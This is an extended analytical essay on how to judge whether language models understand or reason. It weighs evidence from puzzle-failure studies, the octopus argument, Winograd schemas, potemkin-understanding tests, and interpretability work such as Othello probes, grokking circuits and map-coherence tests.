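With *p* at 0.999 and *k* at 3, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a billion, so a run of a million moves would succeed about 99.9 percent of the time. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves would be practically zero. Meyerson and colleagues found that errors repeated on some steps more often than they would if they were independent, and that discarding suspicious answers helped.

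Voting explains only part of the success. Before voting, about one in a thousand of the model's short answers was wrong, and that rate stayed roughly the same as the number of disks grew. At that rate, a single copy working alone would solve eight disks about three times in four. The models could therefore make the right move when they had a strategy and a clear view of the position. Doing the whole task in one go somehow made them much less reliable.

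A deflationist can object that the researchers did much of the work by dividing the task into steps, supplying the strategy and building the voting system. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models can carry out clear instructions, not whether they can find a solution. They note that models asked to solve the puzzle without help most often suggest the same strategy, but that strategy is also widely available online. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models can follow the puzzle's rules, but leaves open whether they could solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

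In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tried to explain why reliability falls with length. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They gave the models an explicit method and relabeled the disks at random so that a memorized solution would not work. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* increased. Since the method left nothing to work out, they argue that the collapse came from small errors accumulating in attention, the part of a model that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one.

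Their formula treats the largest error in an answer as a combination of *q* components, each of which varies randomly around zero with a spread proportional to *c*. The answer is right if the combined error stays below a threshold. Accuracy then depends on *q* and a noise rate *r*, which vary with the model and the prompt. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If a model following this curve is right half the time at 100 moves, it would be right 94 percent of the time at 50 moves and 16 percent at 200. With a constant chance of error per move, it would be right 71 percent of the time at 50 moves and 25 percent at 200. With accumulating noise, accuracy therefore stays nearly perfect for a while and then falls quickly, which can look like a sudden loss of reasoning.

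Across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, the formula fitted the results well in almost every case, but it failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli guessed that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. That kind of excuse could protect any theory, but they tested it by telling the model to follow one specified method, and the formula then fitted. They also predicted that labeling each digit with its place would help the model attend to the right tokens. Labeling improved multiplication so much that the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash with labels did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro without them.

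The formula's good fit is better evidence that errors accumulate than that attention causes them, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of gradual decline, and a version in which errors accumulate more slowly fitted about as well. The formula also doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, when it managed more than 100 moves with ten. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models, a conflict of interest the paper discloses.

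The accumulated errors are a limit on performance if the capacity in question is working out the next move from the rules. They are a failure of competence if it is carrying a long procedure through without help, because a reliable reasoner would notice and correct mistakes. Shojaee and colleagues can fairly claim to have shown that the 2025 models lacked this reliability. They did not test people, who might also slip somewhere in 1,023 moves, though a person with the puzzle on the table would at least see an illegal move.

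### When to accept the excuse

Most of the excuses offered for the puzzle results made predictions that somebody checked.

| Excuse for the failure | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The puzzle had no solution | Mathematical proof, and tests on solvable versions | Survives for river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three |
| The answer exceeded the output limit | Token counts, and shorter puzzles with no answers cut off | Survives only above 12 disks |
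| The model decided to abbreviate | Position of the first wrong move | May explain some answers, but not the general collapse |
| Random choice of tokens caused the errors | Temperature zero | Fails for the one model tested |
| Small errors accumulated | One move per request, and a curve fitted to accuracy | Survives for following a known method, but the cause is uncertain |

These cases suggest that a failure counts as a limit of performance if the same model passes after someone removes the suspected obstacle and leaves the rest of the task alone. A system without the capacity must still be likely to fail the easier test. Lampinen's examples and Hu and Frank's grammar test come close to meeting this standard. Lawsen's short program does not, because a model could have memorized it. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves, so their test meets the standard for following a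 strategy but not for finding one.

Before anyone runs the easier test, its defenders should say which capacity they mean. Otherwise they can count anything the model still can't do as another obstacle instead of as part of the capacity. Deflationists should also commit in advance, because if the model passes, they could claim that reasoning requires overcoming the obstacle that was removed.

If the model still fails after the obstacle is gone, whoever blamed the obstacle should give up that excuse. They may propose another, as defenders of the models did when they first blamed the output limit and then said the model had decided to stop. That isn't dishonest, and the idea that errors accumulate did better than the excuses before it, but each new excuse needs its own test.

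## Changing what understanding requires

Either side can accept a test result and keep its view by changing what understanding requires. If a model passes, a deflationist can reply that understanding takes more than the test measured, and if it fails, an inflationist can reply that understanding takes less. Either reply may be right, because tests do sometimes measure the wrong thing. The replies become a problem when people choose the standard after seeing the score, or when they use a standard that no score could affect and don't say so.

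### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) contains the best-known argument for a demanding standard. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and talk through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and replies in B's place. It manages small talk, but when a bear chases A and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

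Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what its speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn meaning.

The octopus argument combines a prediction with a definition. The prediction is that a system trained only on text will fail when it meets a new practical request. Bender and Koller tried the bear request on GPT-2, an OpenAI model of the time, and got useless replies, but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A deflationist can fairly reply that the internet contains far more about bears than the cable ever carried. But a deflationist who says this concedes that the octopus failed partly because it had too little text, not only because it had nothing but text.

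Under this definition, meaning requires a link to speakers' intentions. If text can't supply that link, then no reply, including good advice about bears, could show that the model grasps meaning. But Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn meaning from text combined with some connection to the world. Developers now train chatbots on human ratings, and often on images too, so even people who accept the definition have to ask whether it still excludes current models.

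Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same training. Models are too small to memorize most of their training text, so they must find another way to guess the missing word, and he argues that guessing well requires semantics. He separates inferential semantics, which covers relations between expressions (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), from referential semantics, which links words to things. He suspects that people who deny models any semantics mean only the referential kind. If so, part of the dispute is about which kind counts as understanding. His argument from memory is less convincing, because a system that can't memorize may still guess by a crude rule, as the systems in the HANS test did when they relied on word overlap.

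### Arguments from training history

The octopus argument belongs to a larger family, which includes the remark that a model "only predicts the next word". Grzankowski and colleagues divide the family into superfluity arguments and exclusion arguments. According to a superfluity argument, the model's training or mechanism already explains its behaviour, so there is no need to mention understanding. According to an exclusion argument, such as Bender and Koller's octopus argument, the training is of the wrong kind to produce understanding.

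A superfluity argument works only if the debunking explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second, and is also the better explanation. The two often don't compete. A neuroscientist can explain in terms of nerve cells why a woman reached for a glass of water without showing that she wasn't thirsty. Anyone who thinks matrix multiplication rules out reasoning in a model has to explain why nerve cells don't rule it out in a person. Grzankowski and colleagues accept one case in which the explanations plausibly do compete. The training text is full of people describing their feelings, which would lead a model to produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

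Deflationists usually claim that their explanation is better than one that appeals to understanding because it is simpler. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity decides the matter only if the explanations are otherwise equal, and that "it predicts the next word" fits every possible output, so it can't be used to forecast any particular one. The second point is a little unfair, since McCoy and colleagues used the training objective to forecast correctly which coded messages models would have trouble with. But a model biased towards probable sentences can still decode messages, so the forecast doesn't show that the two explanations compete.

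In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that because language models work by predicting the next word, they do not perform abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to a plausible explanation. In one of their examples, a user says that Alice found Bob unconscious beside a spilt cup of coffee. The model suggests that he slipped or fainted and judges slipping more likely. Floridi and colleagues hold that the model is reproducing the form of an investigator's reasoning, which it has absorbed from human writing.

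They then answer several objections based on the models' successes. They argue that a model that beats people on a reasoning test may have been trained on many similar examples, and that better models only imitate reasoning more convincingly. In their view, models that write hidden reasoning before answering are still predicting tokens. They add that if developers ever added a separate module for abduction, that would only confirm that models lack abduction now.

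The reply about similar examples is testable, because Floridi and colleagues add that a new twist may defeat a model where a person would adapt. The other replies would fit any improvement, and relying on them also weakens the evidence from failures. Suppose a system that can't reason would pass some test with probability 0.9 by imitating reasoning, and a system that can reason would pass with the same probability. Both would then fail with probability 0.1, so neither a pass nor a failure would help tell them apart. Yet Floridi and colleagues cite models' mistakes on altered analogies and logical fallacies as evidence. This is consistent only if they expect imitation to break down on those tests, in which case a pass should count against their view.

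Exclusion arguments have two weaknesses. First, their claims about training may be false. Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a model's training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may learn to represent people's intentions because doing so helps it predict what they write, and that later training on human preferences makes this more likely. Second, nobody has settled what understanding or experience requires. Someone who thinks that pain needs a body can conclude that models don't feel pain, but opponents need not accept that premise.

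Collins and Thorne are more specific about what the training leaves out. They argue that scientists learn what to take seriously largely by talking in small groups of experts, which models can't join. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper from the fringe of their field. One called it professionally done, but they chose not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the journal or the author and partly because of its style. Collins and Thorne's argument is a good reason to expect models to judge new research poorly, and someone could test this by asking physicists and models to sort the same unpublished papers. It is a weaker reason to doubt that models understand subjects people have written about thoroughly.

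### Standards that are easy to meet

Inflationists can protect their verdict by setting a very low standard for understanding. Søgaard describes a position on which words refer to things because of a chain of use that stretches back to earlier speakers, much as a person's name goes back to a baptism. If belonging to such a chain is enough, then any model trained for long enough on human text understands language, even one that has learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops. Bad answers can't count against this standard, just as good answers can't count against Bender and Koller's definition. Søgaard rejects the standard as too permissive.

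Søgaard also objects to the view that a model must learn from conversation with people to understand language, so that only chatbots qualify. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on dialogue and its parameters happen not to change. On this view, the fine-tuned copy understands language and the identical original doesn't, which he finds absurd. A defender could reply that some properties depend on history, since a perfect copy of a Vermeer isn't a Vermeer. But the defender then has to accept that a user could never tell from a conversation whether the model understood.

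A standard less demanding than a deflationist wants may still be one that systems can fail. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, objects to linguists who concluded that ChatGPT lacks fundamental principles of linguistic structure because it couldn't draw a sentence diagram in one theory's notation. His five-year-old, a highly competent speaker, can't draw one either. "What counts is use!" he writes. He is right that drawing diagrams doesn't measure fluency, since most fluent speakers can't do it.

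As evidence of competent use, Lupyan cites a Turing test run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in 2025. Judges held five-minute conversations with a person and a program at the same time and said which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona, and 36 percent when they hadn't. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time. Programs can therefore fail the test, though the gap between GPT-4.5's two results suggests that the test measures acting as well as competence.

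Following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, Grzankowski and colleagues propose that a system has a belief in a lean sense if it has an internal state with the right content and the right effects on what it does. They raise the objection that if "the model believes it" means only that the model meets these conditions, the claim is trivially true of anything that meets them. They answer that the conditions pick out a real kind of mental state rather than an arbitrary one. That answer is more convincing if lean beliefs have checkable consequences. For example, a model with the lean belief that a shop is closed should advise a customer not to go there, even if nobody mentions closing times.

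| What understanding requires | Could a behavioural test count for or against it? | Other evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training that links words to speakers' intentions | No | Records of how developers trained the model |
| A process that does more than predict tokens | No, if every success counts as imitation | Studies of the model's internal workings |
| Descent from earlier speakers' use of the words | No | The source of the training text |
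| An internal state with the right content and effects | Partly | Studies of the model's internal workings |
| Competent use of language | Yes | None needed |

People can reasonably hold a standard for understanding that behaviour can't test, as long as they say so. They are then defending a view about what the word means, and others can argue with them about that. Trott's axiomatic rejecters are in this position. But they can't also cite a failed test as support, and they need further argument to draw practical conclusions, because a model that lacks understanding due to its training history might still give excellent medical advice.

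### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he hoped would settle whether a machine could think, and he developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. A typical question uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and asks what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer, so grammar alone can't determine it. They tried to exclude questions that word associations would give away, such as asking whether women or pills were pregnant when the women stopped taking the pills because "they were pregnant". They thought a large collection of English text might not help a machine much, and they claimed that a machine that answered a series of these questions correctly would very probably be thinking.

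The best program in a 2016 competition answered 58 percent of the questions correctly, which was little better than guessing. By 2019, language models fine-tuned on similar problems were scoring above 90 percent. Davis, Morgenstern, Vid Kocijan and others later accepted in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that machines had beaten the test, but denied that the machines had gained common sense.

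Inflationists see this as moving the goalposts. The proposers announced a standard in advance, machines met it, and the proposers then withdrew it. Suppose that in 2012 they had given a machine without common sense a 5 percent chance of passing and a machine with it a 90 percent chance. A pass would then have favoured common sense by 18 to 1. Anyone can erase that evidence by raising the 5 percent after seeing the result.

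To a deflationist, the proposers had simply discovered that they were wrong about an auxiliary hypothesis, that their questions contained no shortcuts. Paul Trichelair and colleagues checked a standard set of 273 questions and judged that 37 could be answered from word associations. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues then built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 new problems, using an algorithm to remove those with such associations. The best system scored 79 percent on it, while people scored 94 percent.

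The 37 questions can't explain much, because a program that got all of them right and guessed the rest would score about 57 percent. WinoGrande is better evidence, because systems did worse once researchers removed associations that people hadn't noticed. But 79 percent is still well above guessing, and OpenAI reported 87.5 percent for GPT-4 in 2023. So the proposers had independent reasons to trust their test less, but not to ignore it.

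They also had to give up their expectation that large amounts of text would be of little help, an empirical claim that turned out to be wrong. If a machine without common sense has a 70 percent chance of passing the test instead of 5 percent, a pass favours common sense by only 1.3 to 1. A failure also becomes weaker evidence, favouring a lack of common sense by 3 to 1 instead of 9.5 to 1. A deflationist who gives the test less weight after a pass should therefore give less weight to failures as well.

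### Tests designed for people

Most tests of language models' understanding come from exams written for people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that such exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can reveal the mistake. A model might misunderstand haikus in a way that no person does, and those questions could fail to reveal it.

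In the formal definition, X is the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* labels each piece 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations people could have. A keystone is a minimal set S of pieces of text such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with *f\** on all of S must be *f\**. So a person who gets a keystone right has understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with *f\** on all of a keystone but is not *f\**. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

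The definition concerns only a model's answers, so a model can meet it even if it reaches them by an unhuman process. It is very strict about those answers, because one wrongly labelled piece of text makes an interpretation incorrect. People can never show potemkin understanding, because the definition of a keystone excludes it. Mancoridis and colleagues say this holds "by construction". Whether a particular exam question is a keystone for people is a separate empirical matter, and the whole comparison depends on it.

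In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined 94.2 percent correctly. They then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, writing new ones under set conditions, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit. Two further experiments tested nine models for self-consistency.

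For the three tasks where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers report twice the actual error rate, so a score of 1 means no better than guessing.

| Task | Reported rate | Share of answers that were wrong or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example, after defining the concept correctly | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Write an example under set conditions, after defining the concept correctly | 0.40 | 40% |
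| Edit an example, after defining the concept correctly | 0.40 | 40% |
| Recognize one's own examples in a separate request | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grade one's own answers to related questions | 0.62 | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate the objection that one definition wouldn't convince anyone that a person had understood. They find that also requiring several correct classifications improves later performance only modestly. They say the tasks weren't so hard that people would fail them too, but their evidence is selected examples of mistakes that people wouldn't make, and they didn't give the tasks to a group of people.

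That omission matters because some tasks were demanding. In one, a model might have to write a game with a three-by-three payoff table, no repeated numbers and exactly four outcomes of a specified kind. In another, it might have to illustrate a literary technique in a passage about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity". The psychology examples came from Reddit posts, and three psychologists voted on whether each writer showed a particular bias. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9 percent of the game theory examples but 41 percent of these posts. The model may have failed to understand the biases, or a few paragraphs by a stranger may leave room for disagreement.

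The self-recognition experiment avoids both difficulties because it needs no outside judge. Each model wrote five true and five false examples of each concept, then classified them in separate requests. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 percent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than guessing on game theory. A person might also write a bad example and notice the mistake later, but seldom this often. This is good evidence that those two models had an unstable grasp of the concepts. Other models were more consistent. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself only 1.5 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 4.5 percent.

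In the final experiment, each model took a question it had answered correctly from a widely used set of exam questions, wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also graded versions into which it had deliberately put an error. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting rate a lower bound on potemkins because a model may miss some of its own mistakes. But the rate also counts slips that have nothing to do with the concept. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by far the least consistent models in the self-recognition experiment, were among the three best here, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was the worst. The two experiments therefore can't both be good measures of how well a model grasps a concept.

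### People who make similar mistakes

The usual inflationary reply is that people also err systematically. Grzankowski and colleagues mention experiments in which people study words such as "bed", "tired" and "dream" and later remember, wrongly and with confidence, that "sleep" was on the list. They also compare a riddle about a surgeon with the question about Moses and the Ark, which early or smaller models often got wrong in the way people do. In the riddle, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon about to operate on the boy says, "that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave that answer to versions in which the mother had died in the crash or the surgeon was explicitly a man.

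The comparison with people defeats the argument that a systematic error proves the absence of a capacity, since by that argument people would lack it too. It is much weaker as an explanation of a particular failure, because that would require people to make the same mistake about as often on the same questions. They probably do on the Moses question, but they did much better than the models on Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles. The text of the altered surgeon riddle, unlike that of the Moses question, also flatly contradicts the familiar answer. The comparison would be more convincing if a model corrected itself when asked only to reread the riddle, as people often do.

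Nobody yet knows whether the reply works for potemkins. If people who can define the 32 concepts also misclassified about a quarter of the examples, a correct definition wouldn't guarantee understanding even in people, and the failure wouldn't be peculiar to models. The reply would fail if those people misclassified only one in twenty.

Collins and Thorne tested both people and language models on their new version of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant should switch to have the best chance of winning the car. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse, so a goat might be worth more than a car. All 20 language models advised switching, and none considered this possibility. All ten people who gave usable answers did. Collins and Thorne had discarded four other replies,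 two that were only a yes or no and two from people who disputed the original solution. Even if all four of these people missed the point, ten out of 14 noticed it.

The models' advice is still correct for anyone who wants the car, and the puzzle doesn't mention what the contestant wants. Whether a model should have thought of the goat depends on whether understanding the puzzle means working out the odds or imagining the situation. By the first standard, the people did worse, since two of the ten wrongly said that the remaining boxes had equal odds and none of the models did.

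## Evidence from inside the models

When a model's answers fit both views, researchers can look at how it produced them. A language model calculates in a series of steps called layers, and each layer passes on lists of numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can record every activation and change any of them, which nobody can do with a human brain. But the activations have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they represent, and either side can reject their interpretation.

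### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers read information out of a model with a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from the model's activations. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a probe for truth. Its designers record a model's activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", label them true and false, and give the probe only the activations and labels, not the sentences. If the probe then labels the activations from new sentences correctly, those activations contain something that separates true sentences from false ones.

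A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it finds, which may only be a by-product of the model's processing. A powerful probe may also calculate the answer itself from activations that record little more than the input. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on an untrained copy of the model.

An intervention tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers change the activations to represent a different fact, let the model finish computing and see whether the output changes to match. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) use such interventions to define competence in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*. A model choosing between "crosses" and "cross" should switch verbs when researchers alter its representation of whether the subject is plural, but not when they alter its representation of an irrelevant property, such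 as whether a descriptive phrase follows the subject. A model's competence is its average agreement, from 0 to 1, with the answers that a correct causal account of the task gives under the same changes. A model that relies on a shortcut scores badly because changes to irrelevant properties affect its answers.

An intervention that has no effect is weaker evidence than one that has an effect. In an experiment described by Davies and colleagues, researchers removed grammatical information from the early layers of BERT, but the model often recovered it in later layers. BERT had probably also stored the information in a form that the removal method didn't reach.

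### A model trained on Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of the moves so far doesn't directly give the colour of each disc.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language model trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, and learned to predict the next one. It was not given the rules or any information about the board. In new games, its preferred move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To test whether the model had memorized games, the researchers trained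 another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games it could not have seen was still only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes got 1.7 percent of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26 percent wrong on an untrained copy of the model, so the probes alone could not account for the low error rate.

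For the intervention, the researchers chose a square in an unfinished game and adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different colour for it. They had to repeat this at several layers, because the model otherwise partly undid the change. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves in the altered position, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. The intervention reduced errors per prediction from 2.68 to 0.12. On positions that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained those positions, so the model wasn't recalling what usually came next.

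Linear probes, which can only weigh activations and add them up, had done badly in this experiment. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the problem was the labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning the player about to move and the opponent, and the best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75 to 99.6 percent. They could then flip a disc in the model's representation by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. They took this as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white had seemed the natural categories to people.

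From about the thirtieth move onwards, the model often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Few squares are empty by then, so a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. But intervening on the model's representation of the board still worked in late games, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several mechanisms for finding legal moves.

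Later work found that some of these mechanisms are narrow. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that many of the model's neurons (its smallest calculating units) follow compact rules, and that intervening on them has predictable effects. An invented example is a rule that marks B4 and C4 as captured whenever a player takes A4 and both squares are occupied. This is often right, but fails when the player has no disc at the far end of the line. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the Othello model as having a world model (an internal representation of the situation behind the text) but also relying on brittle heuristics.

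A deflationist could object that a board built from many small rules isn't a model of the game, but the interventions show that the model uses the result as a board, however earlier layers built it. The dispute has therefore moved from whether the model represents the board to how reliably it does so.

### Two ways to do sums

Researchers have fully explained how a few very small networks work. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 plus 20 is 7. At first, the networks were accurate only on the sums they had trained on. Much later in training, their accuracy on other sums rose sharply, a pattern called grokking.

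The researchers found that the trained networks turn each number into a rotation and combine the rotations. A network represents *a* and *b* by the cosines and sines of the angles ω*a* and ω*b*, where ω is a whole number of turns divided by 113. It then uses the identity

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

and a matching one for the sine. Finally, it scores each possible answer *c* by cos(ω(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With ω at one turn divided by 113, the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, so a single rotation barely separates them. The network adds up the scores for several values of ω, and only the right answer does well on all of them.

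The network developed this general method gradually, while memorized answers were still interfering with it. A deflationist who tested the network on new sums then would have concluded that it had only memorized the answers, although it already contained much of the general method.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that the two mechanisms compete, and this theory makes new predictions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, it predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorized answers, and experiments then confirmed this.

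*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these networks as moving from rote memorization to "principled understanding". A deflationist can accept every detail of the mechanism and still object to the phrase, since a network that only adds on a 113-hour clock doesn't know what numbers are for. The two sides then disagree only about what "understanding" means.

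Language models can also do sums without any general method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes their arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a narrow pattern and makes certain answers more likely. One neuron in its catalogue favours results from 4 to 6 and results that fit the digit pattern 005. Together, such neurons could produce a correct sum even though none of them can add. If 37 + 25 activated one neuron that favours answers from 55 to 65 and another that favours answers ending in 2, 62 would be the only answer favoured by both.

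The neurons would give the right answer to many sums that were never in the training text, which counts against the claim that the model has only memorized exact sums. But they don't carry out a general procedure for addition, so the model should do worse on numbers that few of its neurons cover. A deflationist who uses the finding to explain away correct sums should be able to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

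### Whether a model's map is coherent

The Othello probes show that a model can represent the current position, but not that it treats positions consistently. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this on tasks with a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as navigating a street map. They define a model as having recovered the map if, from any location, it can produce every valid route and no invalid ones.

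Checking one step at a time is a poor way to find out whether a model meets this definition. The researchers imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random ignores the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99 percent of positions. The researchers therefore compare longer sequences in two ways. A compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. A distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model separates continuations that are valid from only one of those states.

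The models learned from turn-by-turn directions for journeys in Manhattan, based on taxi records. Some trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and some on random wandering. The table gives scores as percentages. Distinction precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct, and distinction recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

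| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

All three models did very well on the usual measures, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97 percent of the time. But the researchers also reconstructed a map from the routes of the model trained on random wandering, and some of its streets ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. A few mistakes in the routes could not explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

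The weakness hurt navigation when the researchers introduced detours. At every turn, they gave the model some chance of having to take a different, valid turn. When that chance was 1 percent, the model trained on shortest routes went from completing 99 percent of its journeys to about two thirds. The model trained on random wandering still completed 97 percent when half of its turns were random detours, although it had failed the compression test for half the locations. A model with an incoherent map can therefore still handle detours, and the distinction scores better predicted which models would.

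Vafa and colleagues also tested the Othello models. The one trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly even when forced to make different moves. Another, which Li and colleagues had trained on championship games, did badly on both tests and failed immediately when forced to make different moves. Inflationists who cite Othello should therefore say which model they mean, particularly since chatbots learn mostly from text that people wrote for a purpose, and such text is more like championship games than random ones. However, the random-game model was trained on 20 million games and the championship model on only about 112,000, so the amount of data may explain the difference. The taxi comparison has the same problem, with 91 million random routes and 2.9 million shortest ones.

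The researchers tested chatbots with puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the arrangement, but it scored 21 percent on compression, which measures whether a model judges further statements the same way after two sets of clues that leave the same possibilities open. The paper's text puts every model below 40 percent on compression, although its table gives 53 percent for one version of Alibaba's Qwen. The low scores show that the chatbots were inconsistent, but not that they are less consistent than people, because the study didn't test people, who may also treat equivalent clues differently.

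These tests use only a model's outputs, and they revealed a fault that successful probes had missed. But they require a known list of states and rules, which most subject areas lack. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a test for areas without one. Researchers repeatedly train a model on small sets of invented data that fit a theory and examine how it extends each set. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics from planetary orbits should extend the data in ways that obey Newton's laws.

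### Larger models

Neurons in large models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that correspond to one concept. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a method called circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They replaced parts of the model with components that produce similar outputs from the same inputs but are easier to interpret, then traced which features affected which.

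Keller and Eisenmann describe two of the results. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When writing a poem, it identified possible rhymes before starting the line. A memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not need the step through Texas, so the trace is evidence against simple recitation for that question. It is weaker evidence of a general ability to combine facts, because training text very often states both that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

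The researchers' expectations can also influence the results more with this method than with the Othello probes. People have to label and group the features by hand, some features have no clear meaning, and the method works only for some kinds of prompt. A trace through the substitute components is only a hypothesis about the original model. To confirm it, researchers have to change the Texas features in the original and check that the answer changes as the trace predicts.

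Inflationists can use probes for truth to excuse wrong answers. Lennart Bürger and colleagues trained a probe on a middle layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B, and it separated true from false statements with 94 percent accuracy. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that a model that gives a wrong answer may have determined the truth at an earlier stage. They may be right, but the probe shows only that the information was available. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark went further and changed how models treated a statement by intervening on such activations. But according to Friedman and Duede, some philosophers still consider it unclear whether models use these representations to guide what they say.

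### New excuses

Deflationists often object that a small model trained on a game is unrepresentative. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) partly answered this by training seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned very similar features of the board, and the researchers recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on one design. Othello is still far simpler and more rigidly defined than anything people usually talk about, so deflationists can reasonably refuse to extend the result to chatbots. But they can't argue that training on prediction never produces anything beyond surface statistics, because the Othello models are a counterexample.

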